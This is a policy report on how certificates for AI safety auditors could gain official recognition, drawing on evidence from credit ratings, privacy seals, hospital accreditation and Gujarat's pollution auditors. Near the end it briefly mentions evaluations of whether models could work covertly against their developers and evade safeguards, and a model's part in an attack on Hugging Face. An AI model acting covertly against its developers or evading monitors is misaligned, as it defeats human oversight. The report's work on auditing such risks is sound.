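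The effect on yields came mainly from bonds that DBRS rated better than the other agencies did, and it was larger near the investment-grade line. This pattern fits a demand for compliance, because an extra favourable rating can move a bond into a class that more investors may hold. It fits less well with the idea that the SEC's decision persuaded investors that DBRS was good at its job, because unfavourable DBRS ratings should then have raised yields about as much as favourable ones lowered them. The pattern is therefore good evidence for Partnoy's "regulatory licence".

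The study covers only one agency and one decision, and the effect depended on rules that already relied on ratings. Official praise for an AI audit certificate might be worth far less while no rules rely on such certificates.

A lower yield also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard found that companies Moody's rated after the 1975 rule that created the SEC's original list were more likely to default or be downgraded than companies with the same rating before it. This result matches Partnoy's prediction, although the economy also changed after 1975, so the rule's effect is harder to isolate than in the DBRS comparison.

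American officials have since changed both the list and the rules that used it. In 2006 Congress replaced the SEC's informal letters with a registration system, which generally required an agency to have three years in business and statements from ten large investors that used its ratings. About ten agencies are now registered, but the three largest still issue well over 90% of the ratings. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. State insurance regulators had already begun to replace ratings of mortgage securities with estimates of expected losses from outside firms that the regulators chose. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) analyses that change.

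### Who buys a seal that nobody supervises

A certifier can also find customers without a legal mandate. TRUSTe sold its general privacy seal to more than 1,500 websites, some of which paid up to $7,999 a year. The Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation, but it did not inspect TRUSTe's work.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. His data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Edelman matched the results to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites.

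Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

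The seal was a poor signal in Spence's terms, because TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own accounts of their practices and a bad site could qualify almost as easily as a good one. A bad site may also have had more to gain, since a well-known company hardly needed a seal. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

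Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly and went on trusting the seal because of its reputable early members, which gave sites a reason to keep paying for it even if it was worthless. None of the 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. He judged earlier members by how they behaved later, so the trend is only approximate. An AI audit certificate could decline in the same way if the reputation of its first holders attracted weaker auditors who wanted to benefit from it.

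TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman answered that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

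A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter entry requirements, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau, but the evidence that strict vetting produced a better seal is weak. Of its 287 sites in the data, 3 failed, compared with about 7 expected at the ordinary failure rate, a difference that could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine sites were estimated to be more likely to fail than others. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined, while TRUSTe continued to sell its seal. This is only one pair of certifiers, but the outcome fits Faveri and colleagues' fear that issuers of AI audit credentials will compete by making them easier to get.

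### Private approval and public inspection

American hospitals can qualify for Medicare through a private accreditor or a state inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared patient outcomes under the two arrangements. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the 4,400 hospitals studied, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063. The Joint Commission had accredited 2,847 of the 3,337. The records covered more than 4.2 million older patients who had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six kinds of surgery.

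| Outcome | Privately accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients than state-reviewed hospitals, but patients liked the state-reviewed hospitals slightly better. The difference in deaths among medical patients was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

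Hospitals choose their inspector, so these figures don't prove that accreditation has no effect. But this probably makes accreditation look more effective than it is. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have the Joint Commission's approval, and people expect such hospitals to have better results anyway (Advisory Board, 2018). If those hospitals still have little advantage, accreditation is unlikely to add much.

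*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) objected that a study of accreditation had used the wrong measures, because accreditation improves only some aspects of care. It also cited a tally of earlier studies in which 13% were neutral, 5% mixed and 2% negative, which leaves about 80% in favour. Some of the favourable research comes from the Joint Commission, which is itself an accreditor. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited hospitals more often followed recommended treatment for common diseases, but most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

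The evidence on patients' health is more mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covered 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and 5 found none. The studies that linked accreditation to fewer deaths came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared hospitals that followed the accreditor's standards closely with hospitals that did not, so they did not test whether accreditation makes hospitals follow the standards. A later evaluation, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, tracked hospitals over time and found no general improvement. Deaths in hospital may have risen, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

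Lam and colleagues compared two kinds of inspection, so their study doesn't show how patients would have done with neither. The result is mildly reassuring for a government deciding whether to accept private approval, since patients did about as well either way, but it may also mean that neither inspection helped them much. This matters for AI because an official might find that certified and state-approved auditors produce equally clean reports and conclude that both are good. Medicare at least has records of patient deaths, while nobody has a comparable count of the dangerous capabilities that AI auditors missed.

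### Whether customers look at a credential

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studies a large American website where people hire plumbers, painters, electricians and other home service professionals. A customer describes a job, several professionals offer a price, and the customer sees each one's reviews and average rating. Professionals can also upload an occupational licence, and the website shows a badge next to their name once it has checked the licence.

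The check took a median of six days, and its length did not depend on the professional. During those days the professional had a licence but no badge, so the researchers could compare the same person's success just before and just after customers could see the badge. As in the study of DBRS, the standing of a credential changed without any change in the underlying facts.

The data contained about 1.9 million offers from eight months in 2015, and 7% of them led to a recorded hire. Customers were no more likely to hire a professional after the badge appeared, though this first test could have missed an effect of about one percentage point. By contrast, a professional's first review, which was usually five stars, raised the chance of being hired by 2.8 percentage points.

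The researchers also used several methods to estimate the badge's effect alongside price and ratings. Most estimates were close to zero. The largest, which was only marginally significant, made the badge worth about as much as a 2% price cut or a rating 0.06 stars higher.

A separate survey helps to explain why. Of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone to work on their home, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing that person. About 61% were sure the person had a licence, but roughly half of those found out only when they signed the contract. More than a third did not know whether the law required one. More than half still supported licensing rules, so some people may ignore a worker's licence status because they trust the state to keep bad workers out.

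Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser licensing rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in strictness was associated with 2.2% fewer offers per job and 3.2% higher prices, but not with better reviews or more returning customers. They warn that reviews can miss rare accidents and faults that customers don't notice.

That warning applies much more strongly to AI safety audits. A customer can judge a painter by looking at the wall, but a developer might give the highest rating to the auditor who caused the least trouble.

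The published version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), reports some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If so, a certificate may matter most for an auditor without a track record, such as a junior one looking for a job, and the near-zero effect of the badge could understate what a certificate would do in a market without reviews.

### Pay, checking and honest reports

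*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many industrial plants to have an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The regulator had to approve auditing firms first, using criteria that covered staff qualifications and laboratory equipment. Gujarat had compulsory audits and officially recognised auditors, which is more than most advocates of AI audit certificates are likely to get soon.

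The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half under the existing system and changed several things at once for the rest:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same measurements again. Auditors knew this could happen.
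- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the reformed one. Their staff, equipment and official approval were the same under both, so differences in competence can't explain the result.

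The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The limits had not changed, but the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, so plants had reason to fear an honest report of a serious violation.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect. The researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, the research funder that supported the experiment. Gujarat began to assign auditors at random in 2015.

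The main doubt about applying the result to AI is whether auditors would have the skill to do the work. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke and had reasons to misreport it, whereas an AI auditor could be honest, well paid and independent and still miss a dangerous capability. The experiment shows that a credential does not ensure honesty, but an AI exam would test competence, and the experiment gives little evidence about how much competence matters when the work is hard.

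### Which results carry over to AI auditors

The studies of DBRS and the home services website have similar designs but very different results. Recognition changed what companies paid to borrow because investors could use a DBRS rating to satisfy a rule. The badge, which showed customers that a provider was licensed, had almost no effect because most of them weren't looking for a licence and it gave them no new legal right. This supports the distinction between creating demand for a credential and vouching for it. Homeowners and bond investors differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an entry on California's register seems much more like the badge than the SEC's list.

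Most of TRUSTe's members paid for its seal without any legal need to, so certificates do not always need official recognition to sell. The seal is a poor model for auditors, though, because it lasted by being easy to get. Together with the evidence on credit ratings, TRUSTe's case suggests that certificates can sell with or without official backing, and that their quality is not guaranteed either way. The hospital study adds little on this point because every hospital in it had some form of officially accepted approval.

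The Gujarat experiment deserves the most weight because the researchers assigned plants at random and studied auditors whose clients paid them. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did. If the state only added a requirement that those auditors be certified, the Gujarat results suggest that lenient auditors would get certified and stay lenient. Certification could still exclude people who don't know how to do the work.

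The small number of AI developers is the largest obstacle to applying these findings to AI audits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find others, and random assignment gave the regulator a real choice. If five developers need one audit a year each, a specialist firm might get most of its income from one or two of them. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual remedies for this problem. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, and regulators in other fields impose waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and clients. But disclosure would mostly show that every specialist depends on the same few companies. Long waiting periods could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of developers do narrow technical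 tasks as subcontractors, without leading the audit.

So few audits would also make it hard to learn whether a reform worked. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants, while a state with five audits a year would need many years to notice even a large fall in false reports. The state would also need a reliable way to detect false reports. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again within weeks, but a second team testing an AI model needs the same version of the model and the same access, and it may miss the same fault.

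A public body with only five audits to review could repeat some of the tests in every one, whereas Gujarat's engineers could revisit only a sample of plants.

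## Proposals for gaining recognition or needing it less

Most proposals to improve AI auditing would give public bodies more say over which firms may do it. Others rely on buyers of audits, such as insurers, that have their own reasons to want competent auditors. Nearly all the proposals concern auditing firms or the companies they audit, so an individual's certificate would usually count only as part of a firm's application.

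### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions. People who already evaluate AI systems would set up an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

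The programme needs no law, so it could start first, examining firms and publishing a list of those that passed. The non-profit would need official backing, because specialists would write its standards but officials could veto them, much as the SEC can veto the PCAOB's rules. It could then take over the programme's tests, inspect the firms' audits and strike off firms that did poor work.

The tiers could follow the paper's four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the techniques for levels 3 and 4. A firm might qualify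 for level 1 audits with an endorsement in cybersecurity, which a private exam could help its staff earn. No current law gives personal certificates such a clear role.

Few people can judge a frontier audit, so inspectors and the auditors they inspect would know one another and move between the two jobs. The paper's 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which might want accreditation. Accounting has a much larger workforce, yet in 2018 American prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and KPMG partners with conspiring to give KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

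Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for separate, published studies of how good the audits and auditors are. Such studies could expose a complacent overseer, but the researchers would need to see much of the same confidential evidence, and some of their funding would come from the audited companies.

An overseer would also need a secure income. The PCAOB is funded by compulsory fees, mostly from thousands of public companies. If an AI equivalent cost $6 million a year (an invented figure) and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.2 million. They could afford that, but if payment were voluntary, one unhappy developer could cut the budget by a fifth by refusing to pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body that would provide both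 accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting private firms write the technical rules as well as check compliance. In what they call regulatory markets, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

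The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the case for such schemes before criticising them. The argument is that officials understand frontier models less well than their developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to keep their standards current.

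*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body authorised by the government would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for harm) when customers misuse its models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model, the victims could still sue the fraudster but would find it much harder to sue the developer. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball proposes certifying the company rather than each model, partly because developers change their models almost every week.

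Neither plan gives personal certificates a set role. A private regulator would choose its own staff and be accountable for the results. If it could lose its licence because its staff missed a danger, it would have good reason to find out which exams identify capable people, and no official would need to recognise those exams.

That works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one by its results. Suppose the government's limit is one serious incident per 100 developer-years (one developer operating for one year is one developer-year), and a bad regulator's clients cause four. With five clients, the regulator accumulates 15 developer-years in three calendar years, and the expected number of incidents is 0.6. Although its clients' incident rate is four times the limit, the regulator would have about a 55% chance (e^−0.6) of recording no incidents in that time.

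The government could examine near misses and repeat some tests instead of waiting for disasters, but then it would need much of the expertise that it licensed private firms to supply. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among private bodies. In a later Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he acknowledges that verifiers could fall under the industry's influence, do only superficial checks, or cost so much that new AI companies cannot enter the market.

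The legal protection creates another danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". If a lenient certificate protects a developer in court as well as a strict one does, the developer has little reason to pay for the strict one. The certificate would then work like Partnoy's regulatory licence, except that the developer would be buying protection from lawsuits.

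### How California's bill changed

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation and sponsored California's SB 813, but the legislature removed most of the idea from the bill.

| Version | Who would choose the private bodies | What they would do | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI models | A presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care |
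| January 2026 | New state commission | Certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates | A certificate, but no presumption |
| Mid-2026 | New state commission | Judge whether a system goes well beyond minimum requirements | An assessment against the state's advanced standards |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Existing state agency | Assess the risks of AI systems | An audit that a court may consider |

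The 2025 version called the private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organisations. By January 2026 they were called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the California Senate's floor analysis from that month, each IVO would have submitted its own plan for reducing risk and certified the models that met its requirements.

Fathom and 21 individuals supported that version, and nine organisations opposed it. The opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies on behalf of injured people. Fathom compared IVOs with the private board that writes American accounting standards and with LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. TechNet, a technology trade group, replied that the bill lacked "clear incentives and sufficient guardrails". It was right about the incentives, because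 without the presumption a developer would have paid for a certificate that gave it no defined advantage in court.

The next version had the state write the rules instead of the IVOs. The commission would have written minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards based on emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. OpenAI supported the final law and the auditor registry, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

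SB 813 was originally a plan to recognise private certificates for AI models, but it became a plan to recognise auditors. Developers lost most of the benefits they stood to gain. Certifiers of auditors fared better, because a state agency must now define what makes an auditor competent, which no earlier law had required an American official to do for frontier AI.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028, the date set by law, to 1 May 2027. It also required the agency to set up the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. Developers choosing auditors for the first Illinois audits in 2028 should therefore be able to read California's criteria, which the original dates would not have guaranteed.

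The order also asked for advice on whether developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the resulting report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report's main recommendations on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Private bodies would have less freedom to write rules than under regulatory markets, but many more clients than under SB 813.

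The report also recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature agrees, a place on the state's list would no longer be an optional title but a permit to do compulsory work. The legislature's agreement is far from certain. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reports and shutdown powers but did not mention auditors in the statement CalMatters quoted.

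Other legislatures have adopted or proposed versions of the model. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

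A certifier would then want one state's approval to count in others. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a one-page briefing for Minnesota legislators, suggests that states recognise one another's standards as they do driving licences. That works for licences because every state tests roughly the same skill, but states have not yet agreed on what an AI auditor must be able to do.

### Who chooses and pays

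The AI Frontiers essay objects that, under all these schemes, developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so a private regulator could lose business by being strict. The Gujarat experiment supports this objection, because approved pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them.

AI auditors describe a milder form of the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This shows that an auditor can depend on a developer for the resources it needs even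 when it takes no fee, but it is not evidence that METR softened its findings.

California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers. Developers would then no longer choose their own auditors, though there are so few of both that the same pairs would often be matched again. The state would also need to decide which auditors are eligible, and a certificate could be part of the eligibility test.

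The AI Frontiers essay favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that trusted a careless audit could lose its own money, so it would have reason to check the auditor. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $300 million, and a careful auditor cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.8%, the auditor saves the insurer $600,000 a year on average (0.2% of $300 million). The insurer would pay for a certificate that reliably identified such auditors, whether or not a regulator recognized it.

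But if the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, the careful auditor is worth $20 million a year to society, and the insurer's financial interest is only 3% of that. A law could require more cover, but insurers may refuse to sell it for a risk with almost no history of claims. Nuclear power had the same problem, and since 1957 American law has combined compulsory insurance for reactors with a cap on liability, while operators share the cost of accidents that exceed the private cover. The insurers do inspect the plants, which is the behaviour hoped for in the essay.

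Developers would still choose their insurer and could look for a lenient one. But a lenient insurer would pay for some of its mistakes, while a lenient auditor may lose nothing. Insurance therefore seems a better source of demand for competent auditors than letting developers choose auditors themselves, mainly for losses that an insurer can afford to cover.

### Accredited gatekeepers and public testers

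Langenbucher would set requirements for auditors before they start work instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Some scholars of financial markets want gatekeepers to be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. She considers this unsuitable for AI because the rules are still changing, unlike the established rules financial auditors work within, and a careful auditor could be ruined for missing something that no accepted method would have found.

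She proposes accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Each client would also need something like a company's audit committee, but designed to help lawyers, engineers and managers understand one another's findings. Auditors would publish their methods and standards in aggregate, with a short certificate or score for each client. An accreditor would have to check whether an auditing firm's staff were competent, and a good personal certificate would already provide evidence of that.

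Notified bodies have failed badly at least once. TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, when French inspectors found in 2010 that the company was using industrial silicone. The EU responded with unannounced inspections and stricter designation. The number of notified bodies for medical devices then fell, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines partly because too few were available. Stricter accreditation may well produce better AI auditors, but regulators should expect companies to wait longer for audits.

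Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most dangerous tests themselves. The usual objection is that governments cannot match AI companies' salaries, but governments could fill some of the staffing gap by contracting private evaluators. This would also create the large public buyer that AI auditors now lack. A testing agency could ask for a certificate in its next job advertisement without a new law.

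A certificate might also reduce political suspicion of evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about catastrophic AI risks. If evaluators get work through their reputation among people who know one another, outsiders may suspect a clique. An exam open to anyone would give newcomers a way in, although passing it would not prove that they were impartial.

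### Buyers who could ask for certificates now

Insurers have begun to ask about AI, but their questions are mostly about the insured company. New standard wordings introduced in January 2026 let American insurers exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks. Companies whose general policies excluded these claims would need a specialist policy, and the insurer could require an audit. Ball notes that an insurer could make verification a condition of cover without a new law.

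The AI Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines the two. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers areas such as security, safety and reliability. An outside firm audits the company that sells the agent, and tests of the agent continue after certification. The seller holds the certificate, and insurers can base coverage on it. The start-up approves the auditing firms but does not appear to require their staff to hold a personal certificate in AI auditing.

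Some advocates of insurance have a stake in it. Ball disclosed that he advises the start-up and owns a small share of it, and two of its staff contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues. AIUC-1 also deals more with agents that answer customers' questions than with whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

Public purchasing could also create demand for auditors, but California has chosen an approach that does not require them. In March 2026 the governor told two state departments to recommend new certifications for AI vendors within 120 days, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. These attestations would be the vendors' own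 statements and would not have to cover catastrophic risk. The federal government's programme for approving cloud services is stricter and has long required assessments from accredited private firms.

Brundage and colleagues want purchasing rules to require frontier AI audits, with the strictest rules for fields such as health and defence. Buyers could easily add a requirement for auditors' qualifications to a tender, but the CMMC suspension shows how easily a government can remove such a requirement later.

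Investors seem to ask more about the audit than about the auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises them to check whether a company commissioned an audit, which framework the auditor used, what problems the audit found and whether the company fixed them. These are sensible questions, but a company could have reassuring answers to all of them even if its auditor was incompetent.

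Developers themselves buy the most demanding evaluation work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators will get access to materials including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI linked the agreements to the voluntary White House accord it had signed.

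ITPro's account describes the evaluators' access and tasks but mentions no certificates. As of November 2026, no insurer, public buyer, investor or developer appears to have publicly required AI safety auditors to hold a personal certificate. Demand for audits has grown without a regulator, but the work has gone to organisations with established reputations.

### What certifiers can do themselves

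A certifier that wants official recognition should probably seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 first, since the US Defense Department required it of the certifiers on its lists. Accreditation takes time because the accreditor wants to see evidence from real candidates in addition to plans.

The certifier can write its exam to test the tasks named in the Illinois Act and in California's law on IVOs, using the same names for them. Officials would then not have to work out how a syllabus about "responsible AI" corresponds to the law. The certifier should keep the general skills separate from the legal wording, though, or each amendment could force it to rewrite the whole exam.

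Separating training from examining is harder for a small certification body, since courses often bring in more money than exams. It could publish the syllabus and let universities and companies teach it. It would lose income, but officials could then trust that it didn't pass candidates just because they had paid for its courses.

Published pass rates would help outsiders notice a certifier that was making its exam easier to attract candidates, but they are unreliable for this when there are few candidates. If 40 people sit the exam each year and each has a 60% chance of passing, the yearly pass rate will usually fall anywhere between about 45% and 75% by chance. The certifier would do better to publish several years of results together, along with sample tasks and the method for setting the pass mark.

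A certifier should also publish how many complaints it received and how many certificates it withdrew. Anyone who had seen TRUSTe's record on complaints could have judged the company for themselves. A new certifier may have no cases to report for years, so an empty record would prove little at first.

The certifier can also join the working groups that California must convene on standards and IVO criteria. If it has exam results, it could give them evidence of how many experienced evaluators failed to find a planted fault.

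### One credential in four places

Suppose a new non-profit offers a two-day exam in frontier safety auditing. On the first day, each candidate has to find a model's hidden ability to help with cyberattacks. On the second, she reads a fictional developer's records and decides whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The non-profit sells no courses and has applied for accreditation in the United States under ISO/IEC 17024. One woman who passed works at an auditing firm with ten employees.

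In Illinois, the non-profit has nowhere to apply for recognition. The firm can include the auditor's certificate in its bid to help show that it employs someone with the expertise the Act mentions, since the second day of the exam closely resembles an audit. But the developer may ignore the certificate and hire a firm it already knows. A short guidance note from the attorney general, stating that an accredited certificate counts as evidence of competence, would change that with little effort.

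In California, she could list the certificate if she registered in her own name. If the firm registers instead, it may have to mention her certificate when it describes its services. According to Mondaq, the form also asks for a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. Her exam result cannot meet that requirement. The certificate would be more useful in an application to become an IVO, which needs staff with "sufficient technical expertise", though the agency has not yet said what proof it will accept.

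The EU offers two routes to recognition. The more official one, through notified bodies, is a poor match because those bodies assess high-risk products such as certain biometric systems, while the certification exam concerns frontier models. The other is through the EU's arrangements for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice need qualified outside evaluators and could accept the certificate as evidence of skill in testing. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, and it could ask for the certificate when it recruits them. No EU text currently mentions such a certificate.

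In Britain, an AI auditor can already work without the certificate. The consortium led by BCS has not yet finished its skills framework. Once it does, the non-profit could show which of the listed skills its exam covers. Because UKAS is a member of the consortium, the non-profit might also find it easier to learn what a British accreditor would expect. It would still need a buyer, perhaps a government department that gave bidders a few points in a tender for having certified staff.

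| Place | Who would judge the certificate | Step on the scale today | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer hiring the firm | Ignored | Guidance on "demonstrated competence" |
| California, register | Nobody | Listed for information, if she registers herself | A line on the form for employees' certificates and their issuers |
| California, IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Undecided | A criterion that accepts accredited exams as proof of expertise |
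| EU, frontier models | Developers, and the Commission when it hires experts | Ignored | A mention in the Code or in a call for experts |
| United Kingdom | Clients | Ignored | A finished skills framework and a public tender |

The non-profit should start with California, because the agency there has to write criteria by a fixed date and consult outsiders. As of late November 2026, about five months remain. The non-profit's accreditation may not arrive in time, so it could ask the agency to accept, for a limited period, exams whose accreditation is pending, much as OSHA did for two established laboratories in 1988. If the agency refuses, the non-profit could return with an accredited exam and a few years of results at one of the regular reviews of the criteria that SB 813 requires.
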